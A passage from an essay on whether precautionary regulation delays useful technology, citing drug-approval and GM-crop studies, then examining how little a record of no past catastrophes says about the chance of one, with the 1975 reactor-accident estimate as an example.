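Some of the best evidence that precaution can delay useful technology comes from medicines. In 1992 Congress allowed the US drug regulator to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to new drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the regulator later withdrew as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. The regulator still required safety tests, so this supports paying for enough reviewers rather than dropping the tests.

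Genetically modified crops are a more disputed example. A 2014 meta-analysis of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that the crops had raised yields by an average of 22% and reduced pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, many of which were slow to approve the crops. Justus Wesseler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting modified maize in 2006. That range depends on assumptions about how many farmers would have planted the maize and how much better people would have eaten.

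Hansen and Tickner put genetically modified crops among their unsettled cases. In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that the modified foods on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones, but reported some farming problems, such as herbicide-resistant weeds. If the food safety fears now count as a false alarm, they probably cost much more than the false alarm over saccharin.

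### Disasters that have never happened

None of these samples includes a technology that killed a large share of humanity. This is weaker reassurance than it seems. If n similar technologies have caused no such disaster, the highest chance p per technology that is still reasonably consistent with the record satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is about 3/n. A hundred safe technologies would rule out only chances above about 3% per technology, and a 3% chance of killing billions of people would be intolerable. The calculation also assumes that the next technology resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if people fear it because it can do something new.

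The record is even less informative about human extinction. As Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010, people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however dangerous it was. This does not apply to smaller disasters, because many people remain to record them.

Evidence about how people behave before a disaster may apply to new technologies better than accident rates do. Companies have a reason to set themselves easy targets, and politicians to favour visible relief, whether or not the danger is new. But many of the corrections in these samples came after the harm had become measurable. Regulators could reduce lead in petrol and watch blood lead levels fall, whereas nobody could use the lessons of a permanent catastrophe.

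For a new danger, people therefore have to rely more on tests, near misses and engineering estimates, which can be very imprecise. According to Hansen and Tickner, an official American study in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, put the chance of a similar accident at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. With about 70 reactors, that meant anywhere from one accident every four years to one every 360 years. The estimate also left out human error.
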